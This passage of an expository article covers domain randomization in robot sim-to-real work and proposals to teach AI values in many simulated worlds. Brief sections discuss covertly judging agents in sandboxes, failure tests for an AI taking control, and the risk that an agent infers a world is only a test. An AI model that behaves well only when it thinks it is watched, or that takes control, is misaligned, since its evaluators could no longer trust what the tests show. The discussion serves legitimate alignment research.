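# Domain randomization and the learning of abstract values in simulation

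## The proposal to teach values in many different simulated worlds

Domain randomization is a method for training a machine-learning system in simulation. The designer builds many simulators with randomly varied appearance, physics and other settings, rather than one that copies reality as closely as possible, so that what the system learns still works in the real world. Engineers have used it mostly on robots, with considerable success. Several AI researchers have approached, from different directions, the more ambitious idea of using it to teach values. They would raise an AI in many different simulated worlds so that it comes to care about the right things rather than how one simulation happened to look.

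Suppose an AI is trained in a simulated village whose inhabitants are cartoon figures with round heads, large eyes and squeaky voices. They go hungry and fall into ditches, and the AI earns reward for helping them. After some simulated years, it helps them reliably. Its makers then connect it to the real world, where it meets a man sitting silently on a kerb in the early stages of a heart attack. Whether the AI helps him depends on whether it learned to help whoever is in need or only figures that look like the villagers. We can't determine which from its behaviour in the village, because everyone in need there was a round-headed cartoon, so both rules led to the same actions and earned the same reward.

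The round head and the squeaky voice are *surface features*, which are perceptible details that may accompany a property but are not the property itself. Being in need is an *abstract property*, which a concept is meant to track across different appearances. The hungry cartoon, the man on the kerb and a dog in a hot car all have it. Consent is another abstract property. A villager who nods when the AI asks to borrow a ladder has probably consented, but a frightened villager may nod without consenting. Head shape becomes a *nuisance feature* when a designer decides that it should make no difference to whom the AI helps. The designer has to decide this because the data don't determine which features should matter. Age might be a nuisance feature in judging who needs food but very important in judging who can consent.

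A *value concept* is a learned concept that helps determine what an agent seeks or avoids. An AI might have a good concept of need but use it only for prediction, for instance to guess that hungry villagers will walk to the bakery. Such an AI could recognize that the man on the kerb is dying and do nothing, because it learned to want contented cartoon characters.

Domain randomization would replace the one village with ten thousand. The inhabitants look like photographs of people in some villages, look like stick insects in others, and exist only as lines of text in others. Gravity, weather and local manners also vary, and some villages contain round-headed puppets that need nothing. The reward for meeting real needs stays fixed. An AI that looks for round heads wastes time on puppets and neglects stick insects, while an AI that tracks need does well in every village. The designer hopes for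 *invariance*, meaning that the AI's response stays the same when a nuisance feature changes. If that works, the AI should treat the real world as another variation and respond to real needs there too.

### Why an AI would need a childhood

All this assumes that someone would raise an AI rather than write down what it should value. That assumption makes most sense for a *brain-like AI*, a hypothetical AI that learns throughout its life by algorithms similar to the brain's. Steven Byrnes, in *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety: Two subsystems* (revised 2026), divides the brain into a *learning subsystem* and a *steering subsystem*. The learning subsystem makes up more than 90% of the brain's volume, including the cortex, hippocampus and cerebellum. It starts life producing more or less random output and learns its concepts from experience. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem,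 is innate and supplies drives and rewards. In Byrnes's admittedly oversimplified example, the human brainstem rewards high social status and the squirrel's rewards burying nuts, so two similar learning systems end up doing very different things. The steering subsystem has no direct access to learned concepts. The genome cannot specify in advance which neurons will store "debt" or "soy sauce", so it cannot wire a reward to them.

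Something during life has to connect innate reactions to learned concepts. Byrnes proposes that circuits called Thought Assessors do this. Each one learns to predict a particular steering signal, such as the one that precedes laughter or tears, and keeps as inputs whichever learned concepts help the prediction. An innate reaction can then come to depend on a concept like "a scientist I admire", which no gene could encode. Asterisk's *The sweet lesson of neuroscience* describes the theory and calls it far from validated in its details, but cites some support from neuroscience, including a 2023 study of mice that found a disproportionate share of the brain's cell types in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. One would expect this if evolution had put most of its species-specific engineering into the part of the brain that does the steering.

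Engineers would write this kind of AI's learning algorithm and innate drives, and it would learn everything else from experience. They could not directly program it to "care about people in need", because it would not have that concept until it had spent time around beings with needs. They could, however, choose where it spent that time. Raising it in the real world would be risky if the drives turned out badly. It would also be slow, because software that learns much faster than people would spend most of its time waiting for them. In a simulation, the other characters can run at the AI's speed, and the engineers can discard a world and start again.

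### Cannell's simulated societies

The most developed proposal of this kind is Jacob Cannell's *LOVE in a simbox is all you need* (2022). A simbox, short for simulation sandbox, is a closed world in which AI agents live together, cooperate and compete while humans watch from outside. Cannell defines alignment as the degree to which one agent optimizes the world in the direction other agents would if they could. He proposes repeated testing to find a design for agents that grow up aligned in this sense.

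The agents start out selfish. Their first drive is *empowerment*, which one can formalize as maximizing the mutual information $I(A;S)$ between the agent's actions $A$ and the later states of the world $S$ that it observes. This quantity is large when the agent's choices have large, predictable effects on what happens next. An agent with this drive will try to understand whatever helps it influence the world, and in a society that means other agents. To predict them, it has to model what they want. Cannell therefore thinks engineers need to do almost no extra work to get agents to *learn* others' values.

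Getting the agent to act on those values is harder. Nobody knows beforehand which of its billions of connections will hold the learned model of what the neighbours want, which is Byrnes's access problem again. Cannell proposes to solve this with correlation-guided proxy matching. The designer gives the agent a crude built-in circuit that responds in roughly the situations where the desired concept should. As the agent learns, some of its own circuits begin to fire in step with the crude one, and this correlation shows where to connect the agent's drive. The drive then improves as the learned concept does. Evolution seems to have used innate detectors in a similar way, but engineers can also raise a first generation of agents in simulation, search their minds for the circuit that represents what others want, prune it, and build it into the next generation as the starting proxy.

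By the end of its upbringing, the agent should have shifted from pursuing its own empowerment to pursuing that of others. Cannell acknowledges that the timing is delicate. If the shift comes too early, the agent never learns enough, and if it comes too late, the agent is already powerful and selfish. Serving others' *empowerment* rather than their particular wishes is appealing because an agent that keeps people able to pursue whatever they may come to want does not need a detailed catalogue of human tastes. The definition of empowerment also does not refer to faces or voices.

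The worlds are partly tests, in which agents face situations where their interests diverge from their neighbours' and panels of human judges score their behaviour. The agents never see the scores and do not know they are being judged. The simplest world might be a text adventure run by a language model. The most elaborate would be fantasy worlds where magic stands in for advanced technology, and where a winning agent must choose between permanent power over everyone and giving up its own life to resurrect and empower the rest. Each world's religion also has to be designed carefully, because an agent that believes it will be judged in an afterlife has a selfish reason to behave well, and the human judges would learn little about it.

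Two of Cannell's claims bear directly on the village. The first is that agents should learn and serve others' values across many kinds of agents, situations and distributions of values, so that they generalize beyond human values. If an AI has worked out what traders, hermits and creatures with no human counterpart want, then perhaps it has learned to find out what whatever being it is dealing with wants, including a human.

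Cannell also claims that "intelligence transcends physics", because a capable agent learns approximations of whatever physics its world has. The simulation therefore only needs to be rich enough to be interesting. Cannell has extended this point to alignment, and contrasted it with simulating nuclear weapons, where small physical errors can ruin the result. For example, leaving a neighbour to starve is recognizably the same act under half the gravity. Cannell also remarks in the essay that an agent raised in a cartoon world could see only a cartoon reality and would have no reason to accept ours as real. Cannell offers this as reassurance that agents will not see through the simulation, but it is also a good reason not to raise an AI in only one simulated world.

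At least one research company, Softmax, is building something similar. Its mission statement, *scaling alignment*, describes training groups of agents in simple game-like worlds until they learn to share goals, then using those groups as the training ground for larger ones, up to a scale at which the agents could align with humans. Softmax wants agents to align through mutual dependence, as cells do in a body, and regards obedience to fixed rules as a trap that gets worse as AI gets smarter. By late 2026 the company was running public leagues of multiplayer games for people and their coding agents, and in *Train, eval, test, repeat* it promises that cooperation and negotiation learned there "carry into the real world". This is a company's description of its own product, and whether the skills do transfer still needs to be tested.

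### Moving the mind or moving the recipe

Either the trained mind or its design could leave the simulation. If the trained mind leaves, it takes the values it learned there. The AI from the village meets the man on the kerb, and how it treats him depends on whether its value concept was need or round heads. The design consists of the learning algorithm, the drives and the plan of upbringing. If only the design leaves, the village AI stays in the simulation. Its makers conclude that the design produced a good neighbour, and they use it to raise a new AI among real people. The new AI has never seen a cartoon and learns what human need looks like from humans, so all that has to carry over is the design's tendency to produce an agent that cares about whomever it grows up with.

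Cannell mainly intends to transfer the agents' design out of the simulation. Under the simbox essay's proposal, an agent's full knowledge would leave only when the strategic benefit is high relative to the risk, and for many agents nothing would leave except a score. Cannell later said more explicitly that the main plan transfers mostly the architecture and does not require moving memories or whole models into the real world. This plan could add as little as one final training run outside the box.

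Adam Kalai (2025), who works on safety at OpenAI, reached a similar idea by different reasoning in *Evaluating Alignment Processes Rather than Models*. He proposed that developers test the training process instead of the finished model, which may be too clever to judge. The process is a program that people wrote, and Kalai compares it to DNA. Developers would run it from the beginning in many simulated environments, each with its own synthetic training data and simulated actors. For each environment, they would also write a short program that defines failure, turning a principle like "don't kill everyone" into a test they can run. The program could check whether the AI took control, whether a malicious actor used it to destroy everyone, or whether it treated people unfairly.

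The attraction is a statistical guarantee. Suppose a training process would fail in a fraction $\varepsilon$ of all the environments in some distribution. The chance that it gets through $n$ independently drawn environments without a single failure is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n .$$

A process that fails in 1% of environments has a less than 5% chance of getting through 299 of them without a failure. So if a process does not fail in any of 299 simulated worlds, its developers have fairly good evidence that its failure rate is under 1%, even if they understand little about the minds it produces. But this test requires 299 complete upbringings, and Kalai agrees that efficiency needs work.

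The guarantee covers further draws from the same distribution, so the real world has to be a plausible sample from it. A broad range of simulations is more likely to include something like the real world than a single detailed replica, which provides no guarantee if it is wrong. The range is also more likely to catch problems even if none of its simulations resembles reality. Kalai compares this to checking whether a treatment works for one person by trying it on many people, or even on animals. He also warns that the simulators might be too strict or too simple, and that developers would have to agree to use them.

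The purpose of randomization depends on whether the mind or the design is meant to transfer. If the mind is to transfer, one learner passes through many worlds, and the variety is supposed to shape its concepts. If the design is to transfer, a new learner grows up in each world, and the worlds serve as a sample for testing the design. A project could do both by making a varied upbringing part of the design and then testing that design in further worlds. Evidence for one kind of transfer is not automatically evidence for the other, and experiments that place a single trained agent in a new environment mostly test whether minds transfer.

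### Which differences to vary

The phrase "many different worlds" doesn't specify what should differ between them. In January 2026 Seth Herd, who had spent about two decades in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, distinguished two ways to broaden training. The designer can vary dimensions that are *relevant* to the judgment or dimensions that are *irrelevant* to it.

Herd's example is a network that his laboratory trained to recognize forks. Lighting, viewing angle and surface pattern are irrelevant to whether an object is a fork, so a designer varies them to teach the network to ignore them. The number of tines is relevant. A good learner that has seen forks with three and five tines should also recognize one with four. An object with two or six tines is harder because it falls outside the range seen in training, and even a person may wonder whether it is a fork. Training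 under more lighting conditions will not help with such objects. Someone has to decide what counts as a fork and include borderline objects in training with the right labels.

For the language models Herd was writing about, the irrelevant dimensions include a scenario's setting and length. The relevant ones are the kinds of decision it involves, such as whether to evade human control or what to do if offered the chance to run the world. A model that has practised ethics only in small chatbot tasks has covered very little of the relevant range.

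In the village, drawing style, voice and body shape are irrelevant, and domain randomization handles nuisance features like these most naturally. The relevant dimensions would include the kind of need (hunger, loneliness, an illness the villager is hiding), what the AI must give up to help, how much power it has over the village, and whether the villager has refused help. Training on ten thousand villages that differ only in graphics might produce an AI that feeds hungry beings whatever their shape but doesn't know how to respond when one refuses help. The worlds need to vary in both irrelevant and relevant features, and they also need correct answers for each variation in the relevant ones.

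### The case for the idea

There is a good argument for teaching values in many simulated worlds. Learners pick up surface features because those features help them succeed in training. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) gives the example of a cow detector trained on cows in grassy fields, which may rely on the grass and miss a cow standing on sand. The obvious remedy is to show it cows on sand, in car parks and in snow, until grass no longer helps it identify them. The same remedy seems to apply to values, and if Cannell is right about their universality, it may even suit them better than it suits physical skills. A robot's grip depends on friction, which a simulator can get wrong. Need and consent depend on how a situation relates to what some being wants or agrees to, and a designer can reproduce that relation in worlds that share almost nothing else.

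Simulation also lets a designer reward the AI for actually helping. In the real world nobody can see directly whether a person is in need, so a trainer rewards the AI for signs of having helped, such as thanks, smiles or good ratings. In a simulated village, hunger can be a number that the designer set, and the reward can depend on that number even when the villager is too proud to mention it. The designer can also make villagers who need help look as if they don't, and the reverse, as often as necessary. Simulation can make rare situations common too. No responsible developer would give an AI control of a real country as a test, but testing it on a simulated country takes only computing time. Cannell observes that engineers already test cars and nuclear weapons in simulation for much the same reason.

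There is recent theory on this side too. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose that developers stop looking for one perfect training objective and write many specific requirements. Each requirement $t$ comes with a loss (a measure of how badly the system does), a range of situations in which it matters, and a threshold $\tau_t$ for acceptable loss. Write $\bar{\ell}_t(h)$ for the average loss of a system $h$ over those situations. The best system is the one that makes

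$$\Pr_t\left[\,\bar{\ell}_t(h) > \tau_t\,\right]$$

as small as possible. This is the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from the whole population of requirements. Because each requirement has its own threshold, a system cannot make up for failing one by doing superbly on another. In their driving example, imitating humans ever more closely on ordinary roads does not excuse hitting a rare obstacle. In the village, feeding a thousand cheerful neighbours would not excuse ignoring one who is unconscious and cannot ask.

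Alignment then becomes a matter of generalization, that is, whether a system that meets the requirements it trained on also meets new ones. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that developers can measure this. They score a system by the amount its loss exceeds each requirement's threshold, squared and averaged over requirements, with losses and thresholds on a scale from 0 to 1. Their simplest method estimates the gap between the system's score on the training requirements and its score on the whole population to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. It needs 3,506 newly drawn requirements and ten examples of each, plus an equal number of fresh examples from the training requirements. The figure does not grow with the size or complexity of the system. Unlike Kalai's test, which gives evidence about a recipe, this one gives evidence about a particular trained mind. Both tests require developers to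 draw fresh cases from a population that represents what they care about. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how to choose requirements that faithfully capture human intentions.

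## Robot experiments with randomized simulators

Most of the evidence that domain randomization works comes from robots. A robot that learns by trial and error may need millions of attempts, and some of them will break it. A simulator can run these attempts quickly and without damaging the robot, but every simulator is inaccurate in some way, such as in how well a surface grips or how quickly a motor responds. Roboticists call this mismatch the *reality gap*. With enough practice, a learner will find behaviour that succeeds only because of the simulator's inaccuracies and fails on the real machine.

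Adding randomness to robot simulators is an older idea than deep learning. Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, in *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, credit Jakobi and colleagues with arguably the first transfer from simulation to a real robot, in 1995. Jakobi's team added random noise to the simulated sensors and motors while the controller learned. Two years later, Jakobi proposed that controllers that perform reliably in a noisy enough simulation will transfer, however inaccurate or incomplete the simulation is. Later researchers randomized the simulator's settings and trained much larger neural networks in it.

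### The procedure

An engineer starts by listing the settings that might differ between the simulator and reality. *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization* (Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2017) describes training a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. The paper lists 95 settings, including the mass of each segment of the arm, the puck's friction, the height of the table and the delay between actions.

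Each setting then needs a range. Peng and colleagues varied the mass of each arm segment from a quarter of its normal value to four times that value, and the damping in the joints from a fifth of normal to twenty times normal. They varied the table's height by only four centimetres.

Training proceeds in episodes, which for the puck were attempts of about four seconds each. At the start of an episode the computer draws a value for every setting, which in effect builds a new simulator, and it holds most of those values fixed until the episode ends. The learning algorithm adjusts the *policy*, the rule that turns what the robot observes into actions. It looks for the policy that earns the most reward on average across all the simulators. In the notation of Muratore and colleagues, it maximizes

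$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim p(\xi)}\left[\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}r_t\right]\right].$$

$\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers in the policy, $\xi$ for the simulator's settings, $p(\xi)$ for the distribution from which the computer draws them, and $\tau$ for the course of one episode. The reward at step $t$ is $r_t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for a little less. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which is learning by trial and error from reward, uses only the inner average, and domain randomization adds the outer one.

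Finally, the engineer copies the policy onto the real robot. The transfer is *zero-shot* if no real-world training follows.

Most engineers draw new simulator settings once per episode. Muratore and colleagues note that nobody has rigorously justified this, but there are good practical reasons for it. If the simulator resized stacked cubes at every step, they would drift apart or overlap. The amount of variation also has to be about right, since too little has no benefit and too much stops the policy from learning.

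### Varying how things look

*CAD2RL* (Sadeghi and Levine, 2016), the first of the modern experiments, trained a drone to fly indoors. Sadeghi and Levine built twelve simulated hallways and trained on nine of them, randomizing the lighting, the furniture and the wall material, which could be wood, carpet, stone or metal. The drone had one ordinary camera. For each image, a neural network estimated how good it would be to fly towards each of 1,681 points in the picture, and the drone headed for the best one. The simulator stored the position of every wall, so it could score these choices exactly.

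In two university buildings, the drone flew about 219 metres in total and collided ten times. A simpler version, which had learned only to detect a metre of free space ahead, collided twenty times over nearly the same distance. Both versions trained in the randomized simulator, so this comparison measures the effect of reinforcement learning rather than randomization.

Sadeghi and Levine tested the randomization separately by having networks mark the open space in 620 real images. A network trained on random textures and lighting beat networks trained on the same hallways with fixed textures and lighting. It also substantially beat a network trained on a realistic reconstruction of one of the buildings in the test. In flight, the drone climbed part of a staircase, although none of its training hallways had one. It also crashed into a reflective glass door, which was missing from its training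 too.

Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, did not try to make their simulator realistic. They hoped that with enough variety the network would treat the real world as one more variation, and the simulated villages rely on the same hope. The network had to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. The simulator gave every surface a random plain colour, gradient or checkerboard, and varied the lights, the camera position and the other objects on the table. The target's colour changed from image to image, so only its size and shape could identify it.

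On 480 real photographs of eight geometric objects, the network's average error was about 1.5 centimetres, compared with 0.3 to 0.5 in simulation. That was accurate enough for a robot to pick the right object out of clutter in 38 of 40 attempts. Accuracy got much worse when a set of 10,000 training images used fewer than 1,000 different random texturings of the scene. Training on 1,000 images worked about as well as training on 10,000 when both sets used 1,000 texturings.

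Tobin and colleagues also removed one kind of variation at a time. Removing the random noise in the images made almost no difference, and fixing the camera made the network slightly worse. Removing the other objects from the training scenes barely mattered when the target stood alone in the test photographs, but it raised the average error from 1.8 to 7.2 centimetres when other objects stood beside the target. The network had learned to ignore texture by training on thousands of random textures, but it did not learn to ignore other objects when its training scenes contained none.

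Tremblay, Prakash and colleagues (2018), in *Training Deep Networks with Synthetic Data*, trained detectors to find cars in photographs of real streets. To make the training images, they placed 36 car models at random angles in front of random photographs, covered them in random textures and surrounded them with floating cones, spheres and trees. They compared the results with those from training on Virtual KITTI, a set of images designed to recreate the real test photographs as closely as possible. They measured performance by average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a detector finds more cars with fewer false alarms.

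Two of the three detectors scored higher with the cartoonish images than with the realistic ones, by 71.5 to 64.6 and by 46.3 to 36.1. The best detector scored slightly higher with the realistic images, by 79.7 to 78.1. In a separate set of comparisons, fixing the lighting lowered the randomized method's score by about six points, and removing the random textures from the cars lowered it by nearly five.

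The experiment shows that variety can make up for a lack of realism, but not that a detector can do without real data entirely. The detectors had already learned from a large collection of real photographs before they saw any synthetic cars, and Tremblay and colleagues decided when to stop training by checking performance on the real test images. Realism may also help in its own right. Muratore and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Alghonaim and Johns, which found that better rendering was associated with better transfer.

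In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues at OpenAI (2019) trained a network to estimate the cube's orientation from three cameras. Without randomized visuals in training, the network's error was 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees on real images, about what random guessing would give. With randomized visuals, the error was 6.5 degrees in simulation and 7.8 degrees on real images.

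### Varying the physics

Randomized physics is harder to handle than randomized appearance, because physics affects the correct answer and appearance doesn't. A slippery puck, for example, needs a different push from a sticky one.

On the real arm, Peng and colleagues' best policy pushed the puck to within seven centimetres of the target in 89% of 28 attempts. It did as well with a packet of crisps stuck to the bottom of the puck. A policy trained without randomization failed in all ten of its attempts. That policy also lacked the memory that the best one had, so a fairer comparison is with a memoryless policy trained on varied physics, which succeeded in 67% of its attempts.

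Peng and colleagues then fixed some settings during training and left the rest random. With the puck's friction fixed, real-world success fell from 89% to 48%. It fell to 29% with a fixed delay between actions, and to 25% without noise in the observations. Timing and sensor noise mattered more than friction, which an engineer might not have guessed.

OpenAI's next task was much harder. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018) trained a five-fingered robot hand to turn a block to one requested orientation after another until it dropped the block, ran out of time or reached 50 orientations. They used narrower ranges than those for the puck, and many were centred on values calibrated against the real hand. The block's size varied by 5%, surface friction by 30% and masses by 50%. They also added crude models of effects the simulator left out, such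 as slack in the motors and tracking markers that briefly disappear, and gave the block small random pushes.

The engineers ran five policies on the same robot, alternating between them in case the robot changed as it wore. Each policy had ten trials:

| Training | Median rotations in a row on the real hand |
|---|---|
| All randomizations | 13 |
| No observation noise | 8.5 |
| No variation in physics | 2 |
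| No added effects (motor slack, lost markers, pushes) | 2 |
| No randomization | 0 |

The difference between medians of 13 and 0 rotations is hard to attribute to luck, even with only ten trials per policy. Randomization narrowed the reality gap but did not close it, since the fully randomized policy's median in simulation was 50. Its results on the robot were also erratic, ranging from one rotation to 50.

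The robot hand could turn a ball only a few times in a row, perhaps because nobody had varied the simulator's settings for rolling. Objects also sometimes caught on a screw hole in the real hand that was missing from the simulated one.

### Letting the ranges widen by themselves

For the Rubik's Cube, Akkaya and colleagues left most of the choice of ranges to an algorithm they called automatic domain randomization. Training begins in a single simulator, set to values measured on the real hand. From time to time, the algorithm fixes one setting at the edge of its current range, draws the others at random, and records how well the policy does. If the average over enough trials is above an upper threshold, the algorithm moves that edge outwards a step. If the average is below a lower threshold, it moves the edge back in. The policy therefore faces harder and more unusual simulators only once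 it does well in the current ones.

If setting $i$ currently runs from $\phi_i^L$ to $\phi_i^H$, the overall width of the $d$ ranges is

$$\mathcal{H}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\log\left(\phi_i^H-\phi_i^L\right),$$

so a higher number means more variety. Akkaya and colleagues first tried the method on the older block task, with up to 50 rotations per trial.

| Ranges used in training | Width $\mathcal{H}$ | Mean rotations, simulation | Mean rotations, real hand |
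|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand in 2018 | −0.348 at most | 42.5 | 2.7 |
| Automatic, small | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 |
| Automatic, medium | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 |
| Automatic, large | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 |
| Automatic, largest | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 |

Policies trained with wider ranges transferred better, but they had also trained longer, because the small, medium and large rows are snapshots of a single run. The most useful comparison is between the hand-set ranges and the large automatic ones, because those two policies used the same network and trained for about two weeks each. They did almost equally well in simulation, but the one with automatic ranges did about five times as well on the robot.

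The simulated tests all used the hand-set ranges, so the policy that scored 42.5 was tested under the conditions it was trained on. From its 500 trials there, one could hardly have predicted that it would score 2.7 on the robot. Kalai's statistical guarantee for training processes has the same limit.

The robot hand had limited success with the Rubik's Cube. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn, and the hand had to turn them without dropping the cube. A hard scramble took 43 successful moves. The best policy, after months of training and roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, got at least halfway in six of ten such trials and completed two. These trials used a cube with sensors inside that reported how far each face had turned. With cameras alone, the policy completed none. The policy with hand-set ranges averaged fewer than two moves.

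### Policies that work out which simulator they are in

There is good evidence that the hand's policy inferred the physics of its environment during the first few seconds of each trial, then adjusted its behavior to suit. This differs from the invariance of the network that ignores texture. An invariant policy would have used one way of turning the cube that works under any physics.

A policy with memory can adapt to the simulator's settings because they stay the same throughout an episode. Without memory, a policy receives the puck's position and speed but not its friction, so it has to choose a push that is tolerable on average. A policy with memory can push more gently after a push sends the puck further than usual. Peng and colleagues and both of OpenAI's hand projects used LSTMs, a kind of neural network that carries information forward from one moment to the next.

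On the real robots, memory raised the success rate with the puck from 67% to 89%, although the lower figure comes from only twelve attempts. With the block, it raised the median number of rotations from 3.5 to 13. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that policies with and without memory learned equally well in a simulator with no randomization, so memory helped when the physics could differ from one episode to the next, rather than simply making the network better at turning blocks.

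The researchers also trained a second, small network to predict from the LSTM's memory whether the block was larger or smaller than average. After five seconds of handling, its predictions were right 80% of the time, although nobody had rewarded the policy for recording the block's size. Akkaya and colleagues repeated the test with their own policies. Accuracy started near chance and rose above 80% for size, but only reached 50 to 60% for the Rubik's Cube's mass, possibly because mass makes less difference to turning its faces. They also found that accuracy for the block's size rose from 68% to 83% over four stages of training, as the training ranges widened.

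To test whether the policy used the information that could be read from its memory, Akkaya and colleagues erased the memory after the tenth flip of the cube in 10,000 simulated trials. The first flip normally took about 1.6 seconds longer than later ones, which settled at around four seconds each. After the erasure, the next flip was slow again, and then the policy sped up as before. The physics had not changed, so the slowdown must have come from losing the stored information.

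When they instead kept the policy's memory and resampled the simulator's physics, the policy slowed down and failed more often, probably because it kept making movements suited to the old physics. Finally, they disabled a random joint in the hand. Failures rose sharply and then gradually declined as the policy adjusted, but it never did as well as a policy that had started with the joint disabled.

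Akkaya and colleagues explain this by the limited size of the network. It can store a solution for each simulator if there are only a few, but when there are far too many to store, it does better to learn a general way of finding out how the current one behaves. The policy can then cope with the real world as one more simulator, even if no single movement works everywhere.

This is encouraging for some of what the village AI has to learn. If a nod means yes in some villages and "I heard you" in others, we want the AI to find out what nodding means in its village and then respect the answer. But an AI that is good at working out which world it is in may also work out that a world is only a test. That problem belongs with the evidence on language models.

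### What randomization costs

The most obvious drawback of randomization is that training takes more computing time. Learning to turn the block took about 3 years of simulated experience (1.5 hours of real time) without randomization and about 100 years (50 hours) with it. In an account of its earlier robot experiments, OpenAI wrote that varying the physics slowed learning by a factor of three, and that learning from images slowed it by a factor of five to ten. Akkaya and colleagues found that the wider the fixed range of randomization, the longer a new policy took to learn. They suspect that if the task were hard enough, a policy that started with a wide range would never begin to learn.

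Hand-set ranges also go out of date. When OpenAI ran its 2018 policy again a year later, the average had dropped from 18.8 rotations to 4.0, presumably because engineers had since modified the hand and its simulator. A new policy trained with the old ranges averaged 2.7. Both the old mind (the policy) and the main part of the old recipe (the ranges) had stopped working well after what seem like modest changes to the hardware. The 2018 result had depended on months of going back and forth between the simulator and the robot.

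In "zero-shot" transfer, the policy never trains on real data, but the engineers still use real data to develop it. They measure the real hand to calibrate the simulator, and they change the randomization ranges after watching the robot fail. Setting the ranges automatically reduces this work, but it still starts from measurements of the robot, and people still decide which settings to vary. Akkaya and colleagues found that a more accurate model of how the finger joints move together improved performance significantly, so the simulator's accuracy still mattered even with randomization.

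Wide ranges can also make a policy too cautious. The hand lost 20 points for dropping the block and gained 5 for reaching a target. If a policy can't distinguish a heavy block from a light one, it may score best on average by always moving slowly and gripping hard. The memoryless policies on the real hand often got stuck and ran out of time, which fits this account. Andrychowicz and colleagues suggest more generally that such policies struggle because they cannot adapt. Memory should reduce the problem, because a policy that has identified the block as light no longer needs to handle it as if it were heavy.

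Randomization can also remove useful information. Real parked cars stand in rows, and a detector can use one car to help find the next. Tremblay and colleagues placed their cars at random, so their detector could not learn this pattern. They think missing structure like this explains why, when set to find nearly every car, their detector raised more false alarms than the one trained on realistic data.

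Further training on 6,000 real photographs made up for some of this. It raised the randomized detector's score to 98.5, about two points above the score from training on the real photographs alone. The randomized detector also beat the one that had started from realistic synthetic images.

### Robots in 2026

Robot researchers still use domain randomization in 2026, usually alongside other methods. *HuMBLE* (2026) describes humanoid robots that learn to walk in a natural style from recordings of people. The training varies the masses of the robot's parts, their centres of gravity and the friction in its joints. With the first policies, the robots looked fine in simulation but stumbled on real floors because their ankles did not yield when a foot landed at an unexpected angle. The engineers then added rough ground to the simulation, with a random change in height at every point on a ten-centimetre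 grid.

Training starts on a flat floor and moves to rough ground later, because randomization might spoil the human style if the policy hasn't picked it up first. Cannell's simulated upbringing depends on timing in much the same way.

The version that Peng and colleagues used for the puck is also still in use. *Humanoid SRL* (2026), on humanoids with extra limbs, draws new values for the robot's dynamics, its contacts with objects and its sensor errors at the start of each episode, with the aim of zero-shot transfer. *Imagine2Real* (2026) takes the robot's movements from AI-generated videos of a robot doing the task, such as carrying a box. It then trains a policy with objects that weigh from 50 grams to 1.5 kilograms and vary in friction and size, which helps the robot do the task with real objects.

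Automatic ranges are also still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses them to train a simulated robot hand to turn a cube, and compares several ways for the hand to explore new movements as the ranges widen. With the same randomization for every method, the best averaged 12.3 successful turns in a row. This figure is not comparable with OpenAI's results on a real hand because both the hand and the test were different.

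Some recent work uses randomization for testing. *LocoManiLab* (2026) offers low, medium and high levels of visual variation. The low level changes textures and lighting, the medium level also changes the camera and how materials reflect light, and the high level adds clutter, lens distortion and new colours for the robot. It also includes three tasks on a real humanoid, to check whether scores in simulation reflect real performance. The real robot learns these tasks from demonstrations by people operating it remotely, so this is not zero-shot transfer. The check is worth making because results can differ widely, as they did for OpenAI's hand, which scored 42.5 in simulation and 2.7 in reality.

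Engineers still use randomization, which shows they think they need it. This is weaker evidence than the 2018 comparison of policies with and without it, but it suggests that better simulators, generated video and large collections of human movement have not made the method obsolete.

### What the engineers already knew

The robot experiments support the part of the village proposal that concerns surface features. When the target's colour varied at random but its shape stayed the same, a network learned to find the target by shape. Similarly, an AI raised among villagers of every shape will probably stop relying on round heads. The experiments also suggest that the designer has to include the puppets as well as ten thousand styles of villager. Tobin's network was trained on thousands of textures but still confused its target with other objects unless its training scenes had included other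 objects.

The experiments give much less reason to expect the AI to handle a kind of variation that its designers never thought of. The failures with the glass door, the ball, the screw hole and the stiff ankles were all of this kind. Setting the ranges automatically would not have fixed them, because an algorithm that widens the range for friction doesn't add glass doors to the simulation.

A larger difference between these tasks and the teaching of values is that the engineers knew what success was, and it was the same in every simulator. The hand's policy received the requested orientation as an input, and the simulator computed the reward from the block's true position. Friction changed how the hand should reach that orientation, but not which orientation was right. Consent can change what counts as success. If a villager refuses help, feeding them may no longer count as success, however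 skilfully the AI does it. The designers of the robot experiments didn't have to decide cases like this.

The experiments also did not test what goal a policy had learned to pursue. An engineer who wants a block turned can count the turns and does not need to know whether the policy is pursuing turned blocks or something that always accompanied them in training, but for the village AI, the main question is which kind of goal it has learned.

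The engineers could also see failures, such as a hand dropping a block or a drone hitting a door. In *HuMBLE*, they saw a robot stumble, worked out why, and added rough ground to its training. Suppose instead that an AI from the village borrows a ladder from a real person who nodded because they were afraid of the AI. Nobody complains, so the AI's makers have no reason to add frightened villagers to the next round of training.

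## What theory says a learner will ignore

Tobin's network learned to ignore colour because its designers varied colour at random. Varying a feature teaches a learner to ignore it only under certain conditions. A designer who forgets these conditions could train an AI to ignore people's refusals, or could leave a clue in the simulation that won't exist outside it.

### When ignoring a feature pays

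Rabinovitz, Grupen and Tamar (2021), in *Unsupervised Feature Learning for Manipulation with Contrastive Domain Randomization*, write each observation as $o(x,e)$. Here $x$ stands for the relevant facts, such as which villager is starving, and $e$ for the nuisance features, such as the pitch of the villagers' voices. If $y$ is the correct answer, $f$ is the learner's rule and $\ell$ is the penalty for a wrong answer, then randomized training minimizes

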